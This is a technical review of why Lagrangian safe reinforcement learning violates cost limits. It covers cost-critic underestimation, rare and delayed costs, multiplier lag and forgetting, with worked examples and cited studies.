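# Cost critic bias, sparse costs and timescale mismatch as causes of constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning

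## How Lagrangian training is meant to keep costs under a limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harm or danger, such as a collision or a robot running too fast. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping total cost under a limit. One widely used family of methods penalizes cost and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, a tool from constrained optimization. Policies trained this way often break the limit while they learn, and some still break it when training ends.

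Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty for unsafe behavior because a penalty fixed in advance may not prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly. The constrained approach instead sets an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that nobody can work out the right fine before training, since the agent will be unsafe if the fine is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Even a fine that eventually produces a safe policy does not ensure safe behavior during training.

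### The constrained problem and its saddle point

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It comprises a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that govern which state follows an action, a reward r and a cost c at every step, and a cost limit d that the designer chooses. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its total cost is the cost return. Some authors discount this total, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some γ slightly below 1, while others count every step in full. Write J_C(π) for the expected cost return of policy π and J_R(π) for its expected reward return. The task is to

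maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The Lagrangian folds both parts into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training looks for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier λ that minimizes it. A pair (π*, λ*) where neither can be improved alone is a saddle point, and its policy π* solves the original problem. π* must stay within the limit, because if J_C(π*) exceeded d, a larger λ would always lower L further and λ* could not be the minimizer. The penalty term is zero at the saddle point, since either J_C(π*) equals d or it is below d and the minimizing λ is zero. L(π*, λ*) therefore equals J_R(π*). For any other policy within the limit, the term −λ*(J_C − d) is zero or positive, so the policy's reward is at most its value of L at λ*. That value is at most L(π*, λ*), because π* maximizes L at λ*, so no policy within the limit has a higher reward than π*.

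Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the Lagrangian method reaches the true optimum even though the problem is not convex in the policy. Maximizing L over policies and then minimizing the result over λ gives the best reward achievable within the limit. The theorem assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Reward and cost returns are both linear in that measure, and the set of possible measures is convex, so for any weighted average of two policies' returns, some policy achieves exactly that reward and cost. Neural-network policies fall slightly short of this optimum. If a network can imitate any policy to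 within ε, its occupation measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99.

The right multiplier does not always single out the right policy, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) showed with a small monitoring task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. A policy that chooses between the permitted moves with equal probability does this perfectly. But when the weights make all three places equally attractive, every policy scores the same, including one that never leaves the first region. With any other weights, the best policy spends too little time in at least one region in every run. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that an agent meets the requirements in the long run if it keeps updating the multipliers while it acts and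 always follows a best policy for their current values. The proof does not cover the policy that remains when the updates stop. A final policy can therefore miss the limit even when the estimates are accurate.

### One round of training

Nobody can compute J_R and J_C exactly for a simulated robot, or find the best policy for every λ, so practical algorithms alternate small updates of the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable). This is called primal-dual training. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, describes the textbook version as an idealized template that practical algorithms implement using sampled estimates. The standard example is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that restrains how far one update can change the policy.

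Each round begins with the program running the current policy for a batch of episodes and recording every state, action, reward and cost. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a batch for the simpler robots held 30,000 steps, or thirty episodes of 1,000 steps each, so a full run of ten million steps had only about 330 rounds.

Next the program trains two neural networks called critics. The reward critic predicts future reward. The cost critic, Q_C(s, a), predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy from there. A common training target is the cost just observed plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state, so the critic learns partly from its own output. Subtracting V_C(s), the average prediction over the policy's actions in state s, from Q_C(s, a) gives the cost advantage A_C, which measures how much more future cost an action brings than the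 policy's usual behavior. A_R is the same quantity for reward.

The policy update then raises the probability of actions with a high combined advantage,

A_R − λA_C,

and lowers the probability of the others. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, works through a drone that serves mobile users and has three options. Flying to a crowded spot at high power has A_R = 5.2 and A_C = 1.4; hovering has 2.8 and 0.2; heading for the charger has 0.7 and −0.5. At λ = 4 the combined advantages are −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7, so the most rewarding action comes last. At λ = 0.2 they would be about 4.9, 2.8 and 0.8, and it comes first. The same critics, with the same predictions, push the policy in opposite directions depending on the price.

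Last comes the price itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is the step size, and the average cost of the episodes just collected estimates J_C. Suppose the limit is 25, the measured cost is 45, η is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. The cost exceeds the limit by 20, so λ rises to 0.20. If the cost stays at 45, the next round brings λ to 0.40. If the cost drops to 15, λ falls by 0.10. The maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the policy for incurring cost. *CSPO* (2026) describes the classical multiplier as accumulating violation over the rounds, which makes it what control engineers call an integral controller.

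If the excess stayed at 20, λ would take ten rounds to reach 2, the value at which the crowded spot no longer scores higher than hovering for Bista's drone. It is hard to know in advance how large λ must become in a real task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks. The multiplier that brought the cost to a given limit depended heavily on both the task and the limit.

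Implementations vary in the order of these steps. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of the widely used code library OmniSafe, describes updating the multiplier after the policy, but its code outline updates the multiplier first, right after data collection. According to the same page, the method is sensitive to the starting value and step size of λ. A large value for either can leave the agent with little reward, and a small one can leave it violating the constraint.

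### Two entrances for cost, and two kinds of data

This loop uses cost information in two places. The policy's gradient uses the cost critic's separate prediction for each step, while the multiplier's update uses a single number per round. In PPO-Lagrangian, that number comes from measured episode costs and does not pass through the critic. Other designs use a learned estimate instead, so a critic's errors can also affect the multiplier. *SafeDiSTL* deliberately divides a team's shared cost among agents and time steps for the policy update but uses the undivided total for the multiplier.

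The critic's prediction may not be on the same scale as the limit d. A limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. For a policy that incurs cost steadily at that rate, a critic with discount factor γ = 0.99 would predict a discounted total of about 2.5. This difference is harmless if the critic is only used to rank actions, but its raw output cannot replace the measured return in a comparison with d.

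It also matters which policy produced the data. PPO is an on-policy method, which means it learns from episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. Off-policy methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store old steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. OmniSafe offers Lagrangian versions of both. Ray and colleagues observe that a standard method without a buffer or a model of its environment must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them, so reuse is attractive when the data include accidents. But a buffer mixes data from many past policies, so its average cost is not the J_C of the current one, and the critic has to predict costs for actions that the current policy would take but that the stored data may barely cover. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a 2022 survey, describes a method that combines the two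 approaches by learning λ from an off-policy estimate of cost while training the policy on-policy.

### The test tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two related collections of simulated tasks, Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym, a point-like vehicle, a car or a four-legged robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The layout changes with every episode. By default, each step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a marked hazard or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the collection. Its additions include velocity tasks, in which a simulated runner earns more reward by going faster but must obey a speed limit. In the version that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes, every step over the limit costs 1. A runner that ignores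 the limit can thus incur a cost on nearly every step, whereas a robot among hazards may go a long time without any.

### What counts as a violation

Under a strict definition, safe learning requires every policy the agent tries to satisfy J_C ≤ d, from the first episode on. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adopts this standard and notes that many CMDP algorithms offer safety only at convergence. By design, Lagrangian training cannot meet the standard, because λ rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that primal-dual methods generally do not guarantee that costs stay within the limit throughout learning.

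The looser standard applies only to the final policy. Ray and colleagues report results for both standards, using the final policy's cost for the looser one and the average cost per step over all of training for the stricter one. With d = 25 and 1,000-step episodes, that average should not exceed 0.025. The average is useful but lenient, since costs that swing widely around the limit can have the same average as steady costs. Across their 18 constrained tasks, the amount by which PPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the limit was 2.6 percent of the amount for ordinary PPO, and their reward was 24 percent of PPO's. Ray and colleagues concluded that Lagrangian methods enforce the limit more or less reliably.

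Later measurements are consistent with that "more or less". With a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues found that the basic multiplier update ended slightly above the limit on four of their eight tasks, with average costs between 25.4 and 27.8 over the last 5% of training. The averages are misleading on some of the other tasks. On one running task, the mean cost was 22.3, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 15.1, so some runs could have finished well over the limit.

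A policy that satisfies J_C ≤ 25 can still exceed that limit in individual episodes. If 95 out of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other five have a cost of 500 each, the average is 25. Some formulations are stricter. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one that requires the cost return to stay under the threshold with probability 1, and Mestres and colleagues limit the probability of leaving a safe region at any point in an episode. A tight enough limit on expected cost can imply the latter: if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05, the probability of even one is at most 5 percent. The two constraints are still not equivalent, and the standard Lagrangian method aims to limit only the average cost.

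### Four diagnoses

Some violation of the cost limit early in training is inherent to the method, but researchers have four explanations for why it lasts so long or continues to the end. The first is underestimation bias, in which the cost critic predicts less cost than the policy incurs, so the policy update penalizes dangerous actions too lightly. The second is that the cost signal may be zero almost everywhere or arrive many steps after the action that caused it, leaving little to learn from. The third is that the multiplier lags, reaching the value needed for the policy's cost only after many rounds of violation and then often overshooting it. The fourth is that step sizes in practical training runs often break a condition of the classical convergence proofs, which require the multiplier to move ever more slowly relative to the policy.

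## The view that cost critics predict too little cost

If the cost critic predicts almost no cost for a shortcut past a hazard, multiplying that prediction by λ still gives a small penalty, and the policy learns to take the shortcut for its reward. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that off-policy Lagrangian methods systematically underestimate cost and break the cost limit as a result. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that on-policy methods also underestimate cost, and that this is a key factor in violations during training. Both papers attribute the bias to the training objective. Training a policy to reduce cost moves it toward actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by chance.

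### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true future cost of 10. The critic's estimates are unbiased, with independent normal noise that has a standard deviation of 2. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate will nearly always pick one whose noise is negative. The lowest of ten standard normal draws averages about −1.54, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 10 − 2 × 1.54, or about 6.9, although its true cost is 10.

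In general, if the noise ε has mean zero,

E[min over a of (Q_C(s, a) + ε_a)] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s, a).

Both teams credit this observation to Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz, who pointed out in 1993 that agents seeking the highest reward end up with estimates that are too high. An agent seeking the lowest cost makes the opposite error, so its estimates end up too low.

The bias matters most where the critic is uncertain and several actions are about equally dangerous. Doubling the noise to a standard deviation of 4 lowers the expected minimum to 3.8. With the original noise but two actions instead of ten, the expected minimum is about 8.9. If one action has a true cost of 10 and the other nine have a true cost of 30, the original noise almost never changes which estimate is lowest, and the bias nearly disappears.

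### How the error grows

A cost critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next step, a method known as bootstrapping. Each such update is called a backup, and errors can build up from one backup to the next. If the policy tends to choose next actions whose cost the critic underestimates, the target is too low, and the critic learns an estimate that is also too low. That estimate later becomes part of the target for the previous state.

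Suppose that choosing underestimated actions takes an amount δ off the next state's value at every backup. A critic with bias b then moves to a bias of γ(b − δ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, an unbiased critic is too low by 0.099 after one backup and by 0.197 after two. The bias stops growing when b = γ(b − δ), which gives

b = −γδ/(1 − γ) = −9.9.

A loss of 0.1 per backup has grown almost a hundredfold.

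This calculation assumes the same error everywhere, which cannot be right for most tasks. For a policy at the usual limit of 25, whose discounted cost is about 2.5, a bias of −9.9 would mean a prediction of −7.4, although costs in these tasks are never negative. On an empty stretch of floor, δ should be close to zero because every action is safe and the critic has been trained on plenty of similar steps. If only one backup in ten is too low by 0.1, the bias is about −1, which is still 40 percent of the discounted cost at the limit.

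Gao and colleagues add that overestimates spread less easily than underestimates. When training pushes the policy to reduce cost, it favors actions with low predicted cost over those with high predicted cost, so underestimates enter the targets for other states but overestimates seldom do.

### A gradient step in place of the minimum

The robots in the test tasks have continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. Algorithms like SAC and PPO adjust the policy a little at a time and never search a list of actions for the lowest cost. To cover this case, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument about reward from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), which introduced the algorithm TD3.

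Imagine one small policy update that aims only to reduce cost. Let π be the policy that would result from the true cost function Q*, and π̂ the policy that results from the critic's estimate Q̂. Averaged over states, the argument runs

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q*(π) ≤ Q*(π̂).

The left inequality holds because π̂ came from following the critic's gradient, which reduces Q̂ the most for a step of that size. The right one holds for the same reason, with the true cost function and π. The middle one assumes that the critic's average prediction at π is no higher than the true cost. Together, the three inequalities mean that the critic underestimates the cost of the policy produced from its predictions.

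An unbiased critic satisfies the middle assumption, so the argument does not presuppose underestimation. It does not apply if the critic already predicts too much cost at π. The argument also requires a deterministic policy, very small steps and an update driven by cost alone, whereas a Lagrangian update combines cost with reward. It establishes only the direction of the error, because one small step can create only a small error. A large bias would have to build up through bootstrapping.

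Fujimoto and colleagues showed that, for reward critics, the bias occurs and accumulates when a policy changes by gradient steps. Many algorithms compute their targets with a second, slowly updated copy of the critic. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, this does not prevent the problem, because the policy changes so slowly that the two copies give nearly the same estimates.

### Why stored data make it worse

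Wu and colleagues expect the bias to be worst in off-policy methods because the critic's errors are larger there. The critic has to extrapolate when the current policy prefers actions that are rare in the replay buffer. Larger errors lower the minimum, as the example with doubled noise showed.

An agent that still interacts with its environment can discover such an underestimate by taking the action and incurring its cost, but the critic may not train on that experience for some time. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses a buffer of up to a million steps in its navigation experiments and draws 256 of them for each update. Once such a buffer is full, the critic first trains on a newly recorded collision after an average of about 3,900 updates. At one update per step and 400 steps per episode, that is roughly ten episodes,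 during which the policy may repeat the mistake.

In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot collect new data to correct cost estimates that are too low. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the learned policy close to the one that generated the data and trains the cost critic to give deliberately pessimistic estimates.

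### Ranking actions versus meeting a limit

Wu and colleagues argue that errors in reward critics do less damage. If a reward critic overestimates every action in a state by 50, the best action still has the highest estimate. Cost estimates need to be accurate in absolute terms because cost has to meet a fixed limit. Suppose the limit corresponds to a discounted cost of 2.5, the policy's true cost is 2.7 and the critic predicts 2.3. The policy violates the limit but appears to meet it, so a multiplier that relied on the prediction would fall when it should rise. For a fixed policy, the λ that minimizes the Lagrangian is infinite if the cost is above the limit and zero if it is below, so near the limit even a tiny error can switch λ between zero and infinity.

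The same reasoning suggests that critic errors should matter most when the cost limit is strict. An error of 0.4 is 16 percent of a limit of 2.5 but twice a limit of 0.2. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which describes a method that plans with a learned model of its environment, attributes the weak results of model-free Lagrangian methods at low cost limits to inaccurate critics.

The contrast between reward and cost is less sharp in the policy update. Like a reward critic, a cost critic that is too low by the same amount for every action still ranks the actions correctly, and the policy's gradient depends only on differences between actions. A uniform error therefore matters only in designs that compare the critic's output with the limit, such as Wu and colleagues' design. Uneven errors can distort the policy update in any design. Under the minimization argument, errors should be uneven because the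 critic is most likely to be wrong about the actions that the policy has come to prefer.

### What the measurements found

Wu and colleagues tested their claim on SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of SAC, in two tasks. At points during training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted cost and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. The critic's estimates were far too low, and the policy kept to the cost limit poorly. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because SAC-Lag was a plain baseline and later off-policy methods, including Wu and colleagues' own CAL, deliberately raise their cost estimates.

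Gao and colleagues found that the cost critics of two on-policy algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, predicted too little cost throughout training in several environments. They estimated the true values by averaging discounted costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. CPO uses estimates of reward and cost to compute a policy step intended to stay within the cost limit, without carrying a multiplier over from round to round. PID Lagrangian uses a multiplier that depends on the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate at which the excess is changing.

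Underestimation is well documented in three quite different algorithms, but its cause is harder to establish. The minimization argument does not easily explain Gao and colleagues' result. Their published pseudocode for MICE, which they built on CPO and PID Lagrangian, fits a cost critic to returns from episodes that the current policy has just produced. This critic predicts one value per state, and its training never searches for the lowest-cost action. The policy can still exploit chance errors in one batch, but the next batch comes from the updated policy and includes the costs it actually incurs. One would expect a much weaker bias than in SAC-Lag, yet Gao and colleagues call the underestimation significant.

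### When nothing pushes cost down

The argument also depends on the multiplier λ. Wu and colleagues state it for λ above zero, and Gao and colleagues for times when the policy is breaking the limit. These conditions differ because λ can be positive, and keep pushing cost down, while the policy meets the limit. If the best safe policy uses its whole cost allowance, λ normally settles above zero. After a violation, λ can also stay positive for many rounds once the cost is low enough.

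At λ = 0 the policy pursues reward alone. Suppose the ten actions from before have equal true rewards, their reward estimates also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. At λ = 0, the cost estimate of the chosen action is correct on average. It is too low by 0.3 at λ = 0.1, by 2.2 at λ = 1 and by 3.1 at λ = 10, where the agent is practically minimizing estimated cost. If the reward and cost errors are related, for instance because the two critics share network layers, some bias can remain at λ = 0, in either direction.

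If minimization causes the bias, underestimation should be slight while the Lagrange multiplier λ is small and grow as λ rises. That explanation fits poorly with violations early in training, when λ is often still near zero.

Initialization can also make a critic's predictions too low at that stage. A new network typically predicts values near zero, while a policy that has not yet learned to avoid cost may incur it steadily. If the policy incurs 0.05 per step, its true discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 5. A critic that starts at zero and learns by one-step backups reaches only about 3.2 after 100 complete rounds of backups and 4.8 after 300. Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that a randomly initialized estimate is likely to be too low in regions of high cost.

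The critic may also lag behind the policy. A critic trained on the policy's earlier behavior predicts too little cost while the policy is becoming less safe and too much while it is becoming safer. Lag alone should therefore produce both kinds of error when costs rise and fall, but Gao and colleagues found consistent underestimation, which counts against lag as the whole explanation. Minimization explains this finding better, because its pressure toward underestimation persists for as long as λ stays positive.

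Both teams plotted the bias against training time, which does not separate these causes. Plotting it against λ would help. An even simpler check would be to train a policy for reward alone, alongside a cost critic that does not influence it. If minimization causes the bias, that critic should show no systematic bias, but if a slow start or a lag causes it, the critic should underestimate cost for as long as the policy's cost keeps rising.

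Gao and colleagues tried to correct the bias with the cost version of TD3's remedy, training two cost critics and using the higher prediction. On two navigation tasks with PID Lagrangian, this reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the similarity between the two networks, but it could equally have a cause other than minimization. The partial success is also only weak evidence that minimization causes the bias, because the higher of two noisy predictions is above their average whatever made both too low.

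In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), Hogewind, Simão and colleagues trained simulated robots from camera images and had less success with TD3's techniques. When the critic's predictions also set the multiplier, the critic's bias prevented the robots from learning safe policies, and the techniques did not correct it. The researchers do not report whether the predictions were too high or too low. They attribute the bias to the robots' limited view of their surroundings, off-policy data and training targets that extend only one step ahead, all of which can distort a critic even without pressure to minimize predicted cost.

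The most recent measurements also suggest causes other than minimization. Li and colleagues tracked the bias of off-policy methods on five navigation tasks, with ten runs per method. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost while the policies broke the limit. The multiplier started at only 0.001. Their own method and two of its competitors add a second penalty, but it takes effect only when the predicted cost is close to or above the limit. A critic that starts out predicting very little cost therefore leaves the policy almost free to pursue reward. Minimization can hardly explain why these first predictions are low. Later in training, the competing methods' estimates were either too high or unstable, but all of those methods use some form of pessimism, so their later errors are weak evidence about an ordinary critic.

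Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is the main obstacle in tasks of this kind, and they attribute the underestimation to rare cost signals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a task where a robot must press buttons among obstacles. Early in training, even their deliberately raised estimates did not exceed the true cost, which they attribute to sparse costs making the critic's predictions harder to learn.

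## The view that cost signals are too rare or too late

Li et al. and Wu et al. both traced low predictions of cost to sparse cost signals, but "sparse" covers several problems. Costs are rare if, for example, a robot collides in one episode out of a hundred. They are late if the decision that makes a collision unavoidable comes hundreds of steps before it. Even frequent and prompt costs can be hard to learn from if a supervisor reports only that an episode as a whole was unacceptable. The remedies also differ. Running more episodes yields more examples of a rare cost but does not shorten a delay, and working out which action caused a cost does not help when a batch of episodes contains no costs.

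### Rare costs

Suppose a policy collides in 1 percent of its episodes, at most once per episode, and each collision costs 1. If the cost limit is 0.005 per episode, or one collision in 200 episodes, the policy's expected cost is twice the limit. With 20 episodes per batch, about 82 percent of batches (0.99^20) contain no collision. The measured cost in those batches is zero, so the multiplier λ falls even though the policy exceeds the limit.

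λ still rises in the long run, because its increases are larger than its decreases. A clean batch lowers it by 0.005η, whereas a batch with one collision has an average cost of 0.05 and raises it by 0.045η. The average change is a rise of 0.005η per batch, but noise hides this trend for a long time. The average cost of a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99/20), or about 0.022. After n batches the expected rise is 0.005ηn and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is 0.022η√n. The rise reaches two standard deviations only after about 80 batches, which is 1,600 episodes and some 16 collisions. With frequent costs, one batch would be enough. If episode costs averaged 50 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 20 episodes would typically exceed the limit by more than five standard deviations.

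Changing the step size η does not help, because it scales the trend and the noise equally. Larger batches make the direction of each update more reliable, but the total number of episodes needed stays the same. For a policy whose cost is twice a small limit d, that number is roughly 8/d, so a limit of one collision per million episodes would take about eight million episodes.

The same shortage affects the cost critic. If the million-step buffer that Li and colleagues used were full of 400-step episodes from this policy, it would hold about 25 collisions. Only about one in 160 training batches of 256 steps would include a collision.

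Rare costs also make a typical estimate too low, even without any pressure to minimize cost. If 99 percent of episodes are free of cost, the average cost over 20 episodes is correct on average, but it is zero in 82 percent of batches and at least five times too high in the others. A critic trained on few episodes will therefore usually predict too little cost. Across many training runs, the occasional overestimates should balance this out, so rarity alone does not explain an underestimate that persists in the average. Rarity does prolong the early phase in which a new critic's predictions are still near zero. Some methods predict a high quantile of cost instead of the mean, but in this example the 95th percentile of the cost return is also zero.

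Rare data are a separate problem from rare costs, because a critic can misjudge an action that the dataset seldom covers even if that action incurs a cost every time. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined a small random problem with 50 states and four actions, and found that the ten largest errors in estimated cost were for state-action pairs that the dataset seldom covered.

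### Late costs

Suppose a robot enters a narrow passage and hits a wall 200 steps later. With γ = 0.99, a collision cost of 1 contributes only 0.99^200, about 0.13, to the correct prediction at the entrance. The critic is also slow to learn even this small amount, because with one-step training targets, each round of updates carries information about the collision back by only one state. The information therefore takes at least 200 rounds to reach the entrance. If each update moves a prediction only a tenth of the way to its target, the prediction at the entrance takes about 2,000 rounds to reach half its correct value.

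PPO implementations usually shorten this path by adding up prediction errors over many later steps when they compute the advantage. A common setting multiplies each error by 0.95 for every step of delay, on top of the discount. Until the critic has learned about the collision, the collision's weight in the advantage at the entrance is (0.95 × 0.99)^200, or about five in a million. A critic fitted to the returns of whole episodes, like the one in Gao and colleagues' pseudocode, can learn about the collision in a single round, but those returns are noisy because each one also includes every other cost along the way.

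Delay also complicates the mismatch between a discounted critic and an undiscounted limit. The discounted and undiscounted totals differ by a roughly constant factor when costs are steady, but for a single event the factor depends on when it happens. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give each violation a cost of 1, end the episode there, and interpret the expected discounted cost as a failure probability discounted over time. By this measure, a policy that crashes at step 200 of every episode has a cost of 0.13, the same as a policy that crashes immediately in 13 percent of episodes and never in the rest. Both would satisfy a discounted limit of 0.2.

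PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier from undiscounted episode costs, so these crashes would keep raising it. But the policy update uses the discounted critic, so it can reduce the penalty by postponing the crashes. Moving the crash from step 200 to step 300 cuts its discounted cost by 63 percent but leaves the episode's cost at 1.

### The cycle of forgetting

Costs can also become rare because training has worked. A safer policy visits fewer dangerous states, so the critic trains almost entirely on safe ones. Because a neural network shares its weights across all states, these updates can also change its predictions for dangerous states. If those predictions fall, the penalty shrinks and the policy starts visiting dangerous states again. λ may also be falling, since the measured cost is below the limit. New accidents then raise the predictions again, and the cycle can repeat.

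Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues first described this cycle, for agents that learn from reward alone, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). They built a simple game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hillside moves left or right by about a hundredth of the hill's width. Reward increases with height, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the episode ends, so the player needs to turn back near the edge. A deep Q-network (DQN), which picks the action with the highest predicted reward, soon learned to do this, but after further training it only moved right. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

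Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger replay buffer only postpones the problem. Even if the agent samples evenly from all its past experience during training, the share of catastrophic states shrinks towards zero as safe experience accumulates. They add a separate network, the fear model, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. Half of the fear model's training data comes from a permanent store of danger states, and the agent's training target includes a penalty proportional to the model's prediction. All agents with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. The benefit was less clear in the video game Seaquest, where reward rose but the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same.

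Simply sampling catastrophic states more often did not improve the DQN. Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent needs a warning some distance ahead of the catastrophe. Their first Cart-Pole runs support this, because in the bad runs the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer stay up. Forgetting and delay therefore both contributed to the failures. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) still recommends separate buffers for safe and unsafe steps, so that training can oversample the unsafe ones. It combines them with a learned model of the environment and a signal based on predicted danger, which may supply the early warning that Lipton and colleagues' oversampling lacked. Gao and colleagues' MICE also stores unsafe states and uses them to raise cost predictions.

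Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested forgetting more directly in *Trial without Error*. They trained an agent to play the video game Pong and declared the bottom of the screen off limits. A program trained on a human's decisions blocked every forbidden move, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. After long training, the agent still attempted about one forbidden move every 80 episodes (0.012 per episode). With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.003, and it fell to zero when the agent also always chose its most probable action. Always choosing that action while learning continued did not help, and the rate was 0.079. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3.

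Continued learning, rather than random exploration, therefore caused most of the relapses in Pong. Saunders and colleagues attribute these relapses to forgetting, although freezing the network also stops every other kind of drift. The agent had no Lagrange multiplier, so a relapse can happen without a falling λ.

In Lagrangian training, λ may even relax more slowly than the critic. In the collision example, a clean batch lowers λ by only a ninth of the amount that a batch with one collision raises it. With a limit of zero, λ cannot fall at all, so any return to danger would have to come from the networks. Training with a zero limit would therefore isolate the critic's part in the cycle. Researchers could also set aside a fixed set of dangerous states and track the critic's predictions for them through long safe periods. Neither Lipton and colleagues nor Saunders and colleagues trained a cost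 critic alongside a multiplier, so their results show that agents can relapse in this way but not how much this contributes to Lagrangian violations.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested Lagrangian methods for forgetting. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a PID Lagrangian method incurred less cost than ordinary PPO, but forgot more than methods designed to retain earlier skills. In one comparison, a combined method called Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the second-lowest forgetting, at some loss of reward. However, the old data in these tests disappeared because the environment changed, whereas in Lipton and colleagues' cycle they disappear because the policy avoids danger.

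### Turning one label into many costs

When a supervisor judges only whole episodes or long stretches of them, a learned model can estimate which steps deserve the blame. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, do this for a fixed dataset. The supervisor stops an unsafe episode at its first violation, and only that step has a cost of 1. A recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step, learns to predict the episode's total cost C from the part seen so far. Writing Ĉ_t for the prediction after step t, the new cost of that step is

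c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_(t−1),

and the last step also receives the remaining error, C − Ĉ_T. Suppose the predictions over four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and the episode ends in a violation. The new costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to exactly 1. The largest share goes to the third step, where the risk rose most.

Gelo and colleagues call a redistribution return-equivalent if it keeps every episode's total cost the same. They prove that such a redistribution leaves the constrained problem unchanged. Because the totals are the same, J_C(π) is the same for every policy. The same policies therefore meet the limit, L(π, λ) has the same value for every policy and multiplier, and the saddle point is unchanged. A network that predicts badly will put costs on unhelpful steps, but the result still holds because the correction at the last step preserves each episode's total.

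The proof uses undiscounted totals, but a critic with γ = 0.99 discounts later costs, so moving a cost 200 steps earlier makes it count about 7.5 times as much. In practice, the redistributed problem can therefore be stricter than the original. The redistributed costs also depend on the whole episode so far, so a critic that receives only the current state cannot predict them fully.

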